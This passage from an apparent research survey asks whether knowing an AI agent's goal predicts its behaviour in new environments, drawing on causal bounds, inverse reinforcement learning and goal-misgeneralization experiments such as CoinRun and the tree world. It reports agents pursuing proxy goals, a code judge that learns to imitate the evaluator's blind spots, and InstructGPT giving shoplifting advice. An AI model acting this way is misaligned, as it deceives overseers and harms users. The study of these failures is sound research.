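Most people would still expect the robot to go to the sign, with good reason. The observer in the medical example sees how much utility each outcome brought in training but doesn't know how the AI believes that utility depends on blood pressure. Someone who knows that the robot's goal is to deliver to the blue sign knows what the robot's utility depends on. If the robot can also see the sign and understands that moving a lamp does not move the mail room, there is little uncertainty about what it will do. The forecast depends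 on those two facts as well as the goal.

Similar knowledge would let an observer predict the AI's choice in the medical case. Suppose the observer knew the AI believed that patients whose blood pressure the drug had fixed at 1 respond like patients who had $Z=1$ without the drug. In training, all the patients with $Z=1$ recovered under treatment 1 and half recovered under treatment 0. The AI would therefore expect recovery rates of 1 and 0.5 for the drugged patients and would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues find that a weaker assumption, that the two groups respond alike only when a third variable is held constant, also narrows the bounds.

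Watching the agent may not reveal these beliefs. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent is not guaranteed to perform well at a set of goals in the real environment, it is possible to construct a false model of that environment in which the same policy performs well. An observer who inferred this model would explain the agent's past behavior well but be wrong about what it believes.

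### Vague changes and additional environments

The hospital's second drug is a precisely described change, but changes are often vaguer. Suppose the AI learns only that something about blood pressure is different at a new hospital, and the observer can't tell how the AI interprets this. Bellot and colleagues prove that no record of the AI's behavior can then rule out any action in any situation. The smallest advantage is $-1$ for every pair of actions, as it would be if the observer had never seen the AI act.

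Some information about the new environment improves on this. In another version of the example, the hospital moves the AI from mostly young patients to older ones, and the AI learns that 90% of the new patients have $Z=1$, compared with 40% in training. For patients with $Z=1$, the bounds are about $-0.55$ and $-1$, so the observer still can't rule out either treatment. The method behind these bounds is cautious, and an agent may be predictable even when the method fails to show it.

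Observing the agent in several environments can help more. Suppose a change fixes blood pressure and diet at new values, and only 30% of the patients at the first hospital already had both. The record from that hospital rules out nothing. At a second hospital, every patient already takes the blood pressure drug and 90% already have the new diet, so the change affects only 10% of the patients there. If their results match those in the constructed case, the bound is again 0.4.

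The second hospital helps because part of the change is already present there. Data on more patients from the first hospital would not help, since the calculation treats the probabilities there as known exactly. The observer can take the worst case for one treatment from one hospital and the best case for the other treatment from another, provided the AI is grounded in both.

### A goal known only through a proxy

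So far the observer has known what the agent is maximizing, but an evaluator may know only something that usually goes along with it. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, $Y^*$, instead of the recovery that doctors record. The observer knows only that a patient who recovers is also healthy according to $Y^*$ with probability at least $\alpha$.

The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 is then

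$$\min \Delta_{1 \succ 0} \geq \alpha\, P_1(Z{=}1, Y{=}1) - 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the bounds for the two treatments are $0.9 \times 0.4 - 1 = -0.64$ and $0.9 \times 0.2 - 1 = -0.82$, compared with $-0.4$ and $-0.8$ when the goal was known. With $\alpha = 0$, both are $-1$. Bellot and colleagues conclude that a proxy goal can still constrain behavior if it is related closely enough to the goal the observer can measure.

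But the right-hand side can never be positive, because $\alpha$ and the probability are both at most 1, so knowledge of this kind narrows the range but can't rule out either treatment. Even in the constructed case, where the known goal settled the choice of treatment, the bound would be $0.9 \times 0.8 - 1 = -0.28$. The observer knows that the AI's notion of health usually includes recovered patients, but it might also include every patient who failed to recover, in which case treatment 0 could look perfect to the AI.

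The observer also needs to know how often the proxy $Y^*$ counts patients as healthy when they didn't recover. Suppose the probability of this is at most 0.1. The bound in the constructed case then becomes $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.6 - 1 = 0.26$, which again rules out treatment 0. So a proxy relationship can be enough for a forecast if it limits errors in both directions.

Friedl and colleagues note that this approach covers only proxies that remain statistically correlated with the measured utility after the change. In the medical example, the correlation carries over for patients who already had $Z=1$, because the drug does nothing to them. It does not carry over for the robot, because the sign and the lamp agreed in every training building but disagree for every parcel in the new one.

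### Differences between goals that never matter

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated the details of a goal that can affect behavior from those that make no difference to it in any environment.

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviorally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every environment with the same states. For example, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each has no effect on any choice. No experiment can distinguish between equivalent reward functions, a limit they call *representational unidentifiability*, but this doesn't make forecasts worse because the same behavior is optimal under each function.

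*Experimental unidentifiability* remains when an agent's behavior in the environments observed so far fits two reward functions that would lead to different choices elsewhere. In one example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. It might care only about $x$, or it might also get a smaller reward from a square $y$ on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true. The agent's behavior in a second layout shows that $y$ is rewarding, and its behavior in a third shows that it prefers $y$ when $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11 steps away.

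If experimenters can choose the environments freely, they can remove this second kind of uncertainty to any desired precision. Amin and Singh's procedure first offers the agent direct choices between pairs of states. Each experiment compares many pairs at once and halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar series finds the worst. The procedure then offers a choice between staying in a state $s$ and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. If the agent stays, then

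$$R(s) \geq \alpha R_{\min} + (1-\alpha) R_{\max}.$$

Raising or lowering $\alpha$ after each answer narrows the estimates of every state's value at the same time. The number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the allowed error. For a thousand states and an error of 0.01, about 27 experiments would be enough.

This is the best formal case for forecasting behavior by knowing an agent's goal. After a few well-chosen experiments, the forecaster could predict the agent's best action in untried environments, up to the permitted error. But this assumes that the agent understands the dynamics of every environment and acts optimally in all of them. Amin and Singh also consider it unrealistic that an experimenter could rearrange an agent's world at will. When only some environments are available, they show that choosing the most informative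 one at each step works nearly as well as the best plan with the same number of experiments.

These experiments can never rule out a constant reward function. An agent that gets the same reward everywhere is indifferent among all actions, so it may behave in any way, including exactly as observed. Experimenters therefore have to assume that the agent's reward isn't constant.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this line of work with a result on transferring a reward learned in chosen environments to arbitrary new dynamics. The result includes a measure of how far the aspects of the reward that matter under the new dynamics fall outside those the earlier environments covered.

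### Differences that appear when the dynamics change

Without such experiments, goals that are equivalent in training can lead to different behavior after small changes to the environment. One reason is that training does not determine the rewards for events that never happen in it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for agents that act with some deliberate randomness in a fixed environment, that observers can identify a reward only up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, the harmless kind of addition in the robot's second reward function. The other alters rewards for events that have zero probability in that environment, and these events may be common in the next one.

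Skalse and colleagues found another problem when rewards depend on where an action leads. If an action can lead to several states, observing the agent's policy gives information only about the action's average reward across those states. They use the term *$S'$-redistribution* for a change that moves reward among the states but keeps this average fixed.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the danger with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. Two reward functions with the following values fit their description:

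| Movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right, up or down | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left, up or down | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, under either reward, trying to go right earns 1 on average, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. Even an arbitrarily long record from this grid would not be enough to distinguish the two rewards. If the floor dries, so that the agent always moves in the direction it intends, it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

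Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any chosen pattern of average rewards, there is a second reward function that is equivalent to the first in training and has the chosen pattern wherever the dynamics have changed. Skalse and Abate show that a change in a single state is enough to lose every guarantee. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and some candidates that fit the training policy are then at a distance of 1.

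A change in the agent's patience has a similar effect. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination for a reward of 1, or take a detour with a reward of 90 on the first step and −100 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth $90 - 90 = 0$, so the agent goes straight. With a discount factor of 0.8, the detour is worth $90 - 80 = 10$, so the agent takes it. Adding these two rewards to a detour that previously had none is potential shaping when the discount factor is 0.9, so an observer who saw only the more patient agent couldn't have known about them.

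The rewards in these examples are odd, and a forecaster might reasonably think that training is unlikely to produce an agent that likes diagonal steps to the right but dislikes straight ones. The theorems don't cover how likely such goals are, and the redistribution theorem depends on allowing rewards to vary with the result of an action. Skalse and colleagues note that redistribution disappears if rewards depend only on the current state and action. Knowing that a goal has this simpler form is therefore useful to a forecaster, even before learning which goal it is.

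### Goals that agree on every training label

The goals in Friedl and colleagues' result are much more natural. Their lemma about ambiguous training environments applies, for example, to an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer correctly labels every training example. The AI may learn to report whether code is correct or to report what the engineer would say. Both goals earn a perfect score in training, but they lead to different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

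They prove that perfect labels don't remove this risk. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may return one that simulates the evaluator. Like the lemma, this result doesn't show how probable that outcome is.

The result changes if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to anticipate, because the two goals then disagree on some training examples and the AI gets more reward by repeating the mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that every *robustly capable* agent, meaning one that acts optimally for the training objective under every shift, must then simulate the evaluator. This is bad for honesty, but it helps forecasting, because someone who knows the engineer's blind spots can predict which faulty programs such an agent will call correct. Perfect labels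 would have left two forecasts possible.

### What the assumptions contribute

All of these forecasts assume some degree of competence, good choices and a stable goal. Bellot and colleagues test how much competence matters by letting the AI's probabilities in training differ slightly from the real ones. With a permitted difference of 0.1, their estimates of the two medical bounds fall to $-0.55$ and $-0.88$. In the constructed case, the same error could reduce each of the two probabilities by 0.1 and lower the bound from 0.4 to 0.2, which would still rule out treatment 0. If there were no limit on how wrong the AI's beliefs could be, we could infer nothing from the record about what it expects from either treatment.

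Predicting an action from an expected advantage requires the assumption about choice. An agent that doesn't notice small differences may pick the worse of two similar options, so Bellot and colleagues require the smallest advantage to exceed a threshold $\lambda$ instead of zero. The forecast in the constructed case holds for any AI that reliably chooses the better treatment when the difference is at least 0.4. It would fail for an AI that chose at random, even if the observer knew that AI's goal and beliefs perfectly.

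This assumption matters even more when the observer has to infer the goal first. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes perfectly optimal behavior has no guarantee of a correct inference if the agent departs from optimality in any systematic way. Another observer might assume that the agent sometimes errs but takes its best actions most often. If this is true, the inferred reward will have the right best actions in the observed environment, whatever the pattern of the agent's errors. Neither observer has a guarantee if the agent's beliefs about the environment's dynamics differ from those the observer attributes to it.

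A stable goal connects the old environment to the new one. Amin and Singh combine experiments by assuming that one reward function explains them all. If an agent preferred $x$ to $y$ in one environment and $y$ to $x$ in another that offered the same choice, the only rewards consistent with both preferences would make it indifferent between $x$ and $y$, and the forecaster would expect either. In the medical example, if the AI's notion of health after the change had no known connection to recovery, $\alpha$ would be zero and the bound would be $-1$, however accurate its beliefs and good its choices.

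## Whether the proxy goal would have predicted the failure: goal misgeneralization experiments

The theorems allow very strange goals and don't show which goals ordinary training produces. Two papers from 2022 supplied the first experimental evidence. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play simple video games in which pursuing a proxy earned as much reward as pursuing the intended goal, or nearly as much. They then changed the games so that the two goals led to different behavior. Shah and colleagues added five cases, two of them with language models. For each case, we can ask what a forecaster would have expected in the changed setting if they had known the proxy goal, and what they would have expected if they had known only that the system lacked certain dangerous goals.

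### Going to a place instead of an object

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

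A forecaster who knew that the proxy was "move right" would have expected this failure. The forecaster could also have predicted that the agent would collect a visible coin exactly as often as an invisible one, because an agent that only moves right hits the coin only by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so the coin still had some influence that "move right" doesn't account for. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and network, and their agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

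In the corner maze, the agent is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when the experimenters moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They also trained mice with the cheese anywhere in a larger region around that corner. Going to the corner then no longer reliably led to cheese, but the mice kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. CoinRun agents were easier to train out of their proxy. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins everywhere.

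A forecaster therefore can't assume that a proxy is gone because training included some counterexamples. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a result that helps explain why. Suppose total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1, training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best, and the proxy and the intended goal conflict in 1% of training levels. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses no reward in the levels without a conflict and at most 1 in each level with one. Its average reward is therefore within 0.01 of the best, so training may stop at it. If the goals conflict in most levels after release, the same policy does badly.

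The theorem shows only that this can happen, so it can't be used to determine which of the two games would need more counterexamples. In the accompanying experiments, standard training again produced goal misgeneralization in grid worlds. Training that repeatedly selected the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score made the failure less common but did not always prevent it.

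### Color, shape and random seeds

Langosco and colleagues trained another mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in the maze. They then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. If the designers meant the mouse to collect lines, going to the gem is goal misgeneralization. The mouse chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. The proxy goal seemed to be "go to the yellow object."

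A forecaster who gave each object a probability of 0.5 would have had one bit of surprise per trial. One who knew the proxy and gave the gem a probability of 0.89 would have averaged 0.50 bits. One who treated the proxy as almost certain and gave the gem 0.99 would have averaged 0.74 bits, because each trip to the line would have been very surprising. Knowing the goal helped, but a forecaster who knew it could still misjudge how reliably the mouse would pursue it.

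Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, later found that "yellow" was the wrong description. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line, but others still preferred the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and its training mazes.

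The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that each agent learns to detect its target through a particular channel, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. An agent that relies on red detects little in a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on green can detect both objects, and the researchers think these are the agents that chose the line.

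To check this, they measured each agent's preference for a green line over a red one. That preference accounted for a little over half of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that shape also mattered to it.

A forecaster who relied on the yellow proxy would have been badly wrong about many agents in the green-line test. The correct goal also differed between agents, so knowing what the training procedure usually produces would not have been enough. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, for example, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tended to matter more than color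 for a different set of maze agents.

### Means that became goals

Three of the cases involve something that was useful during training only as a means to an end. In the keys-and-chests game, an agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that concentrated on finding keys did well. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them, which delayed the reward and earned nothing extra.

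A language model has since shown something similar without any training in the game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reliably used a key when a locked door blocked its way. When the experimenters removed the door, the key became useless but still influenced the agent's behavior. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

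The shield world is a grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point for touching a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Shah and colleagues trained some agents in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always present and shields were valuable. They then ran these agents for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early on, but those trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields and ended up with fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

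The short episodes contained information that could have corrected the agents. They ate some apples and received points, and they never received a point for picking up a shield. But always preferring shields worked well in those episodes, so training didn't discourage it. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

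The third case used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. They then tested it on expressions with zero to three unknowns. The model handled one and three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked "What's 6?" and gave 8 only after the user replied.

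The sample dialogues fit several goals, including asking for each unknown, asking exactly two questions, and asking at least one question before answering. The results for one and three unknowns are evidence against the goal of asking exactly two. Shah and colleagues name asking at least one question as the proxy goal. It correctly predicts that the model will ask a needless question when there are no unknowns, but not that it will ask three questions when there are three. To predict that, the forecaster also has to know that the model asks for whatever it needs.

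### Trees, a bad guide and a shoplifting question

In the tree world, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops. It learns continually, and nobody resets the world. When $n$ trees remain out of a maximum of ten, the probability that a new one grows is

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

The growth rate is about 0.22 with five trees left, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce. Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of the world, and as the agent became better at chopping, it cleared most of them completely. It then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to chop sustainably. When they set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never came back. A forecaster who knew that the agent's proxy was to chop as fast as possible would have predicted the collapse. *Reproducing the tree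 gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes an independent rebuild of this world, done as groundwork for replicating the result.

The agent that followed a bot through colored spheres in the wrong order came from an earlier project on learning by imitation. Shah and colleagues used it as an example of goal misgeneralization, though it wasn't designed to be one. During training, the expert bot left at random moments, so the agent had to remember the correct order and continue alone. In the test, the bot stayed throughout. The proxy "follow the partner" predicts both the agent's route and the direction of its score, because an agent that follows a bad guide more closely collects more penalties.

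The last case may not be goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its fine-tuning consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" worked as well as the intended goal. But the developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first. If the raters would have preferred the advice to a polite refusal, the reward favored the wrong behavior, which is goal misspecification. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers. The distinction affects what needs fixing, but a forecaster who knows that the model tries to be informative even when this is harmful can make the same prediction either way.

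### What a hazard list would have covered

Neither paper used a hazard list. The last column of this table gives an example of a hazard that a cautious developer might have listed for each system.

| Case | Forecast from the proxy goal | Result | Possible entry on a hazard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Runs past the coin to the right-hand end | Generally did so | Seeking out enemies |
| Corner maze | Goes to the corner without cheese | Did so | Avoiding the cheese |
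| Yellow gem | Chooses the gem | Did so in 89% of trials | Avoiding both objects |
| Keys and chests | Collects keys it can't use | Did so, but also opened chests | Hoarding resources |
| Shields and apples | Collects shields after the monsters are gone | Did so, but also collected apples | Hoarding resources |
| Trees | Chops until no trees are left | Did so in most copies, then learned restraint | Destroying the forest |
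| Needless questions | Asks a question when there are no unknowns | Did so | Giving false answers |
| Wrong-order bot | Follows the bot and collects penalties | Did so | Sabotaging the partner |
| InstructGPT | Explains how to steal | Did so in the published example | Helping criminals |

In most of these cases, the hazardous goal being ruled out is unrelated to the failure. Suppose a forecaster gives a CoinRun agent a probability of 0.45 of pursuing the coin, 0.45 of moving right and 0.10 of seeking out enemies. Ruling out seeking enemies raises the probability of moving right to 0.50, which reduces the forecaster's log loss by 0.15 bits when the agent runs past the coin. Learning that the agent has the proxy goal of moving right reduces it by up to 1.15 bits.

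An entry for hoarding on a list of hazardous goals would have been relevant to the keys and shields, but only if the evaluator tested for it in the right setting. In mazes like the training mazes, where keys were scarce, the agent's key collecting would have looked sensible. An evaluator who used a maze with plenty of keys would have found the hazard instead of excluding it, and so would have come close to identifying the agent's goal.

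The tree and InstructGPT examples show that ruling out a harmful goal does not rule out the harmful behavior. The tree agent probably did not have the goal of destroying the forest, because it earned points for chopping trees and not for clearing the forest, but the forest disappeared anyway. Similarly, a model that answers every question informatively can help a thief without having any goal concerning crime.

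### The permeable wall

In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent trying to move right behaves the same as one trying to reach the end wall, even when the coin has been moved. Langosco and colleagues ran a further experiment that distinguished the two goals and also showed that two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies.

The agent's network has two outputs. The *actor* chooses the next action, and the *critic* estimates how much more reward the agent will get. The critic's estimates help improve the actor during training, but they have no direct effect on the trained agent's actions.

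The experimenters first tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate. The maps were hard to interpret in detail, but the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. An evaluator who studied only the critic could reasonably have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

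Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or turned back after passing through, while one whose goal was to move right should have kept going. The agent passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, but the agent kept going.

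An evaluator who trusted the critic might have given the agent a 0.9 probability of staying at the wall. The first time the agent passed through, that evaluator's surprise would have been 3.32 bits, compared with one bit for someone who knew nothing about the critic and gave each outcome a probability of 0.5. Accurate knowledge of the critic, a goal-like part of the system, would have made the forecast worse because the critic did not control the agent's actions, and the evaluator needed to know what the actor had learned.

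Which part matters depends on how a system chooses its actions. In Ngo and colleagues' planning system, errors in the part that scores consequences would directly affect what the system does. The CoinRun critic could also matter if the agent kept training in the new levels, because the critic's estimates would again shape the actor. Conversely, Langosco and colleagues point out that a critic might learn the correct values while the actor still pursues a proxy, so finding correct values in the critic would not show that the agent is safe.

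The result also shows that a forecast depends on how the goal is worded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the CoinRun agent as going to the coin's original location. That description gives the right forecast in ordinary levels, but with a permeable wall it wrongly implies that the agent will stop where the coin used to be. Even "move right" is ambiguous, because the test does not distinguish an agent that always heads right from one that tries to reach the rightmost point. These agents would behave differently in a level where the path briefly turns left.

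### Where knowing the proxy was not enough

The training episodes fit a range of goals, from preferring shields only when monsters are present, as intended, to always preferring them. The shield agents trained on short episodes ended up with goals somewhere in between. In notes to their videos, Shah and colleagues say that these agents did not switch completely to apples once the monsters were gone. A forecaster who knew the proxy only as "collect apples and shields" would have expected the agents to collect needless shields. To predict how many, the forecaster would also have needed to know how strongly the agents preferred shields to apples in each situation.

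The tree agent's behavior also fell between two extremes, and it changed over time. Shah and colleagues scored its chopping on a scale where 0 is about the rate produced by random movement and 1 is the fastest possible rate. Around the collapse, the agent scored well above 0 even with only one to three trees left. During the recovery, it scored close to 0 with that few trees. By the end, its score was close to 0 with up to six trees and rose sharply at seven. A goal identified before the collapse would have predicted the collapse well but been misleading about the agent's later behavior.

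The agent's goal may not have changed. Perhaps it was always trying to maximize the number of trees it chopped and only later learned how trees grow back. In that case, its early failure came from a false belief about the forest, and a forecaster would have needed to know that belief as well as the goal.

The keys-and-chests game displays the keys an agent already holds in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those images and left the remaining chests unopened. Hardly anyone would have expected this from the goal "collect keys." A person distinguishes a key in the maze from a picture of a key in the inventory, but the agent's input was an image that contained both. As with the color channels, the forecaster needed a description of the goal in terms of the features the network responded to.

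Neither "follow the partner" nor "visit the spheres in order" would have helped predict that the sphere agent would get stuck when its view was upside down. To predict where it would get stuck, one would have needed to know how the network processes inverted images. The yellow-gem mouse also occasionally got stuck in a corner, so even a successful proxy forecast has to leave some probability for capability failure.

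### Testing whether behavior serves any goal

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization includes a test for this problem, which compares two explanations of a system's behavior. Either the system pursues a reward function, which makes it an *agent*, or it runs a fixed program, which makes it a *device*. They tried the test in a 20-by-20 grid. An agent's goal could be any accessible square, with equal prior probability for each. A device had a fixed action for each kind of cell it might face (empty, wall, start or goal), and all such programs were equally probable. Both explanations allowed for some random moves.

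They then generated four kinds of path. In the table, a lower number in the second or third column means the path was more probable under that column's explanation.

| Path | Negative log probability as an agent | Negative log probability as a device | Probability that it was an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
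| Random moves, then a memorized route if the path crosses it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly classified the second path as goal misgeneralization and the third as a capability failure. It can also identify which goal best explains a path, using the version of Bayes' rule from the delivery robot's case.

However, the experimenters scripted these paths instead of taking them from trained networks. The second path imitates what the corner-maze mice did, so the figures support the definition but do not show how the real agents would score. The figures also depend on which devices the experimenters allowed, and those devices could respond only to the cell in front of them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable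 in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that Langosco and colleagues' definition requires low reward without specifying what counts as low.

The test is also limited for forecasting because it classifies a path, so the agent must act first. If the path clearly serves a goal in one new setting, that is a reason to use the goal for the next forecast, but it doesn't guarantee that the forecast will be right. The sphere agent would probably pass the test while following the wrong-order bot, yet it pursued no evident goal when its view was inverted.

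### Hindsight and selection

Researchers proposed most of these proxies after seeing the behavior. Langosco and colleagues hypothesize a goal for each of their agents and say that the existence of a plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. This is reasonable for showing that goal misgeneralization happens, but a goal proposed after watching a mouse run to the corner is bound to fit that run.

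The way Shah and colleagues selected their cases makes the problem worse. They included only cases in which they could attribute a goal to the system in the new setting, meaning that it did almost as well as possible at some nontrivial task. This excluded any system whose behavior no simple goal could explain, so the collection cannot show how often knowing a system's goal would predict its behavior. They also acknowledge that they designed many of the examples to produce goal misgeneralization and that these provide little evidence about how likely it is in practice.

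The team recalls some of the work that the published cases leave out. In early versions of the shield world, agents ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. Other agents never learned to plan their routes competently. The tree world began as a continual-learning version of the shield world, but the team couldn't find an algorithm that worked. The agents usually failed even to learn to collect shields, so the team removed the shields and kept adjusting the simpler world.

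Many other attempts never produced results good enough to publish. In one, the team guessed that a language model that summarized news articles might learn that stating real-world facts is important. If so, it should invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The model sometimes did, but its behavior was mostly strange and didn't look like competent pursuit of that goal. The proxy the team had named in advance therefore predicted the model's behavior poorly.

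Some of the published cases hold up better because someone had named the proxy before the test:

- **Keys and chests.** Matthew Barnett suggested this environment in 2019, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. The idea was that an agent trained with scarce keys would learn to collect keys, and that with plentiful keys it would spend all its time on them and earn nothing. The trained agent did collect useless keys, but it also opened chests, so the forecast was right about the direction and exaggerated the effect.
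- **Needless questions.** The team first guessed that a model might learn to value gathering information for its own sake, and then wrote a task to test this. It worked immediately.
- **Shields and apples.** The team had this mechanism in mind from the start. However, it adjusted the environment until the effect was clear, which makes this weaker evidence than the needless questions.
- **CoinRun.** "Move right" began as a description of behavior already seen, but it then succeeded with agents that had played no part in suggesting it. These included the agents in Shah and colleagues' repetition and one that another group had trained and published earlier. The permeable wall was a new test as well, and it could have gone the other way.

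In an earlier version of the experiment, agents trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. Predicting from that preference for color would have been right when the later choice was between a yellow gem and a red line, but wrong for many agents when the line was green.

The origin of the corner maze experiment suggests that proxies are hard to guess beforehand. The experiment came from an idea of Evan Hubinger's, in which a green arrow marks the end of a maze during training and appears somewhere else in the test. The proxy in that proposal was following the arrow. The mice that Langosco and colleagues trained instead ignored the visible object, the cheese, and went to its usual location. The experiments differed in other ways, but a forecaster who applied the proposed proxy to the new maze would have wrongly predicted that the mouse would go to the cheese.

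Hindsight is hard to rule out in the other three cases. The account of InstructGPT is based on one published answer. The developers of the sphere agent had already noticed that it followed bad guides and had suggested training it with a wider range of partners. In the tree world, the team arrived at its final design by simplifying one that had failed.

Even in the best cases, the advance forecasts depended on someone guessing the right proxy, and Shah and colleagues say that their account of goal misgeneralization doesn't predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another one. They suggest a more systematic experiment that would avoid much of the selection problem. Researchers would vary, in tests, features that stayed fixed during training and count how often goal misgeneralization results. If they also recorded a forecast before each change and kept the cases where no goal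 fit, the results would show how often knowing a proxy helps.

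## Forecasts checked against environments held back from the forecaster

Researchers proposed most of the proxies in the 2022 experiments after watching the agents. A broader philosophical objection is that a goal may not be able to predict behavior at all. If an agent's goal is whatever best summarizes what the agent does, then "the goal predicts the behavior" is true by definition and uninformative. Someone who sees a mouse turn left at every junction could say that turning left is its goal, but this would add nothing to the record of its turns.

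### Goals as tools for prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his account of goals on their close link to prediction. As MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) summarize his view in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, we are justified in attributing goals and other mental states to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. A person could also predict the delivery robot's route from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but it is much easier to treat the robot as wanting to reach the blue sign.

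MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a number. For a proposed goal, they build a model of an agent that pursues it with some degree of consistency and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, the probability of action $d$ in situation $s$ is

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}},$$

where $U$ is the utility the goal assigns to results and $\beta$ is the degree of consistency. They choose the $\beta$ that best predicts the agent's behavior and measure how much better the prediction is than a random guess.

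Suppose cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, which moves toward it 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the best value of $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, which makes the model also choose the cheese 80% of the time. The score is 0.19, which means the model reduces surprise by 0.28 bits per choice. A mouse that always went to the cheese or always avoided it would score 0.69, or one bit, because the same utility predicts both behaviors equally well.

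The measure would be worthless if the proposed goal could refer to the actions themselves, because every deterministic agent perfectly pursues the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over other variables, such as the agent's position. They mention penalizing complicated goals as another remedy.

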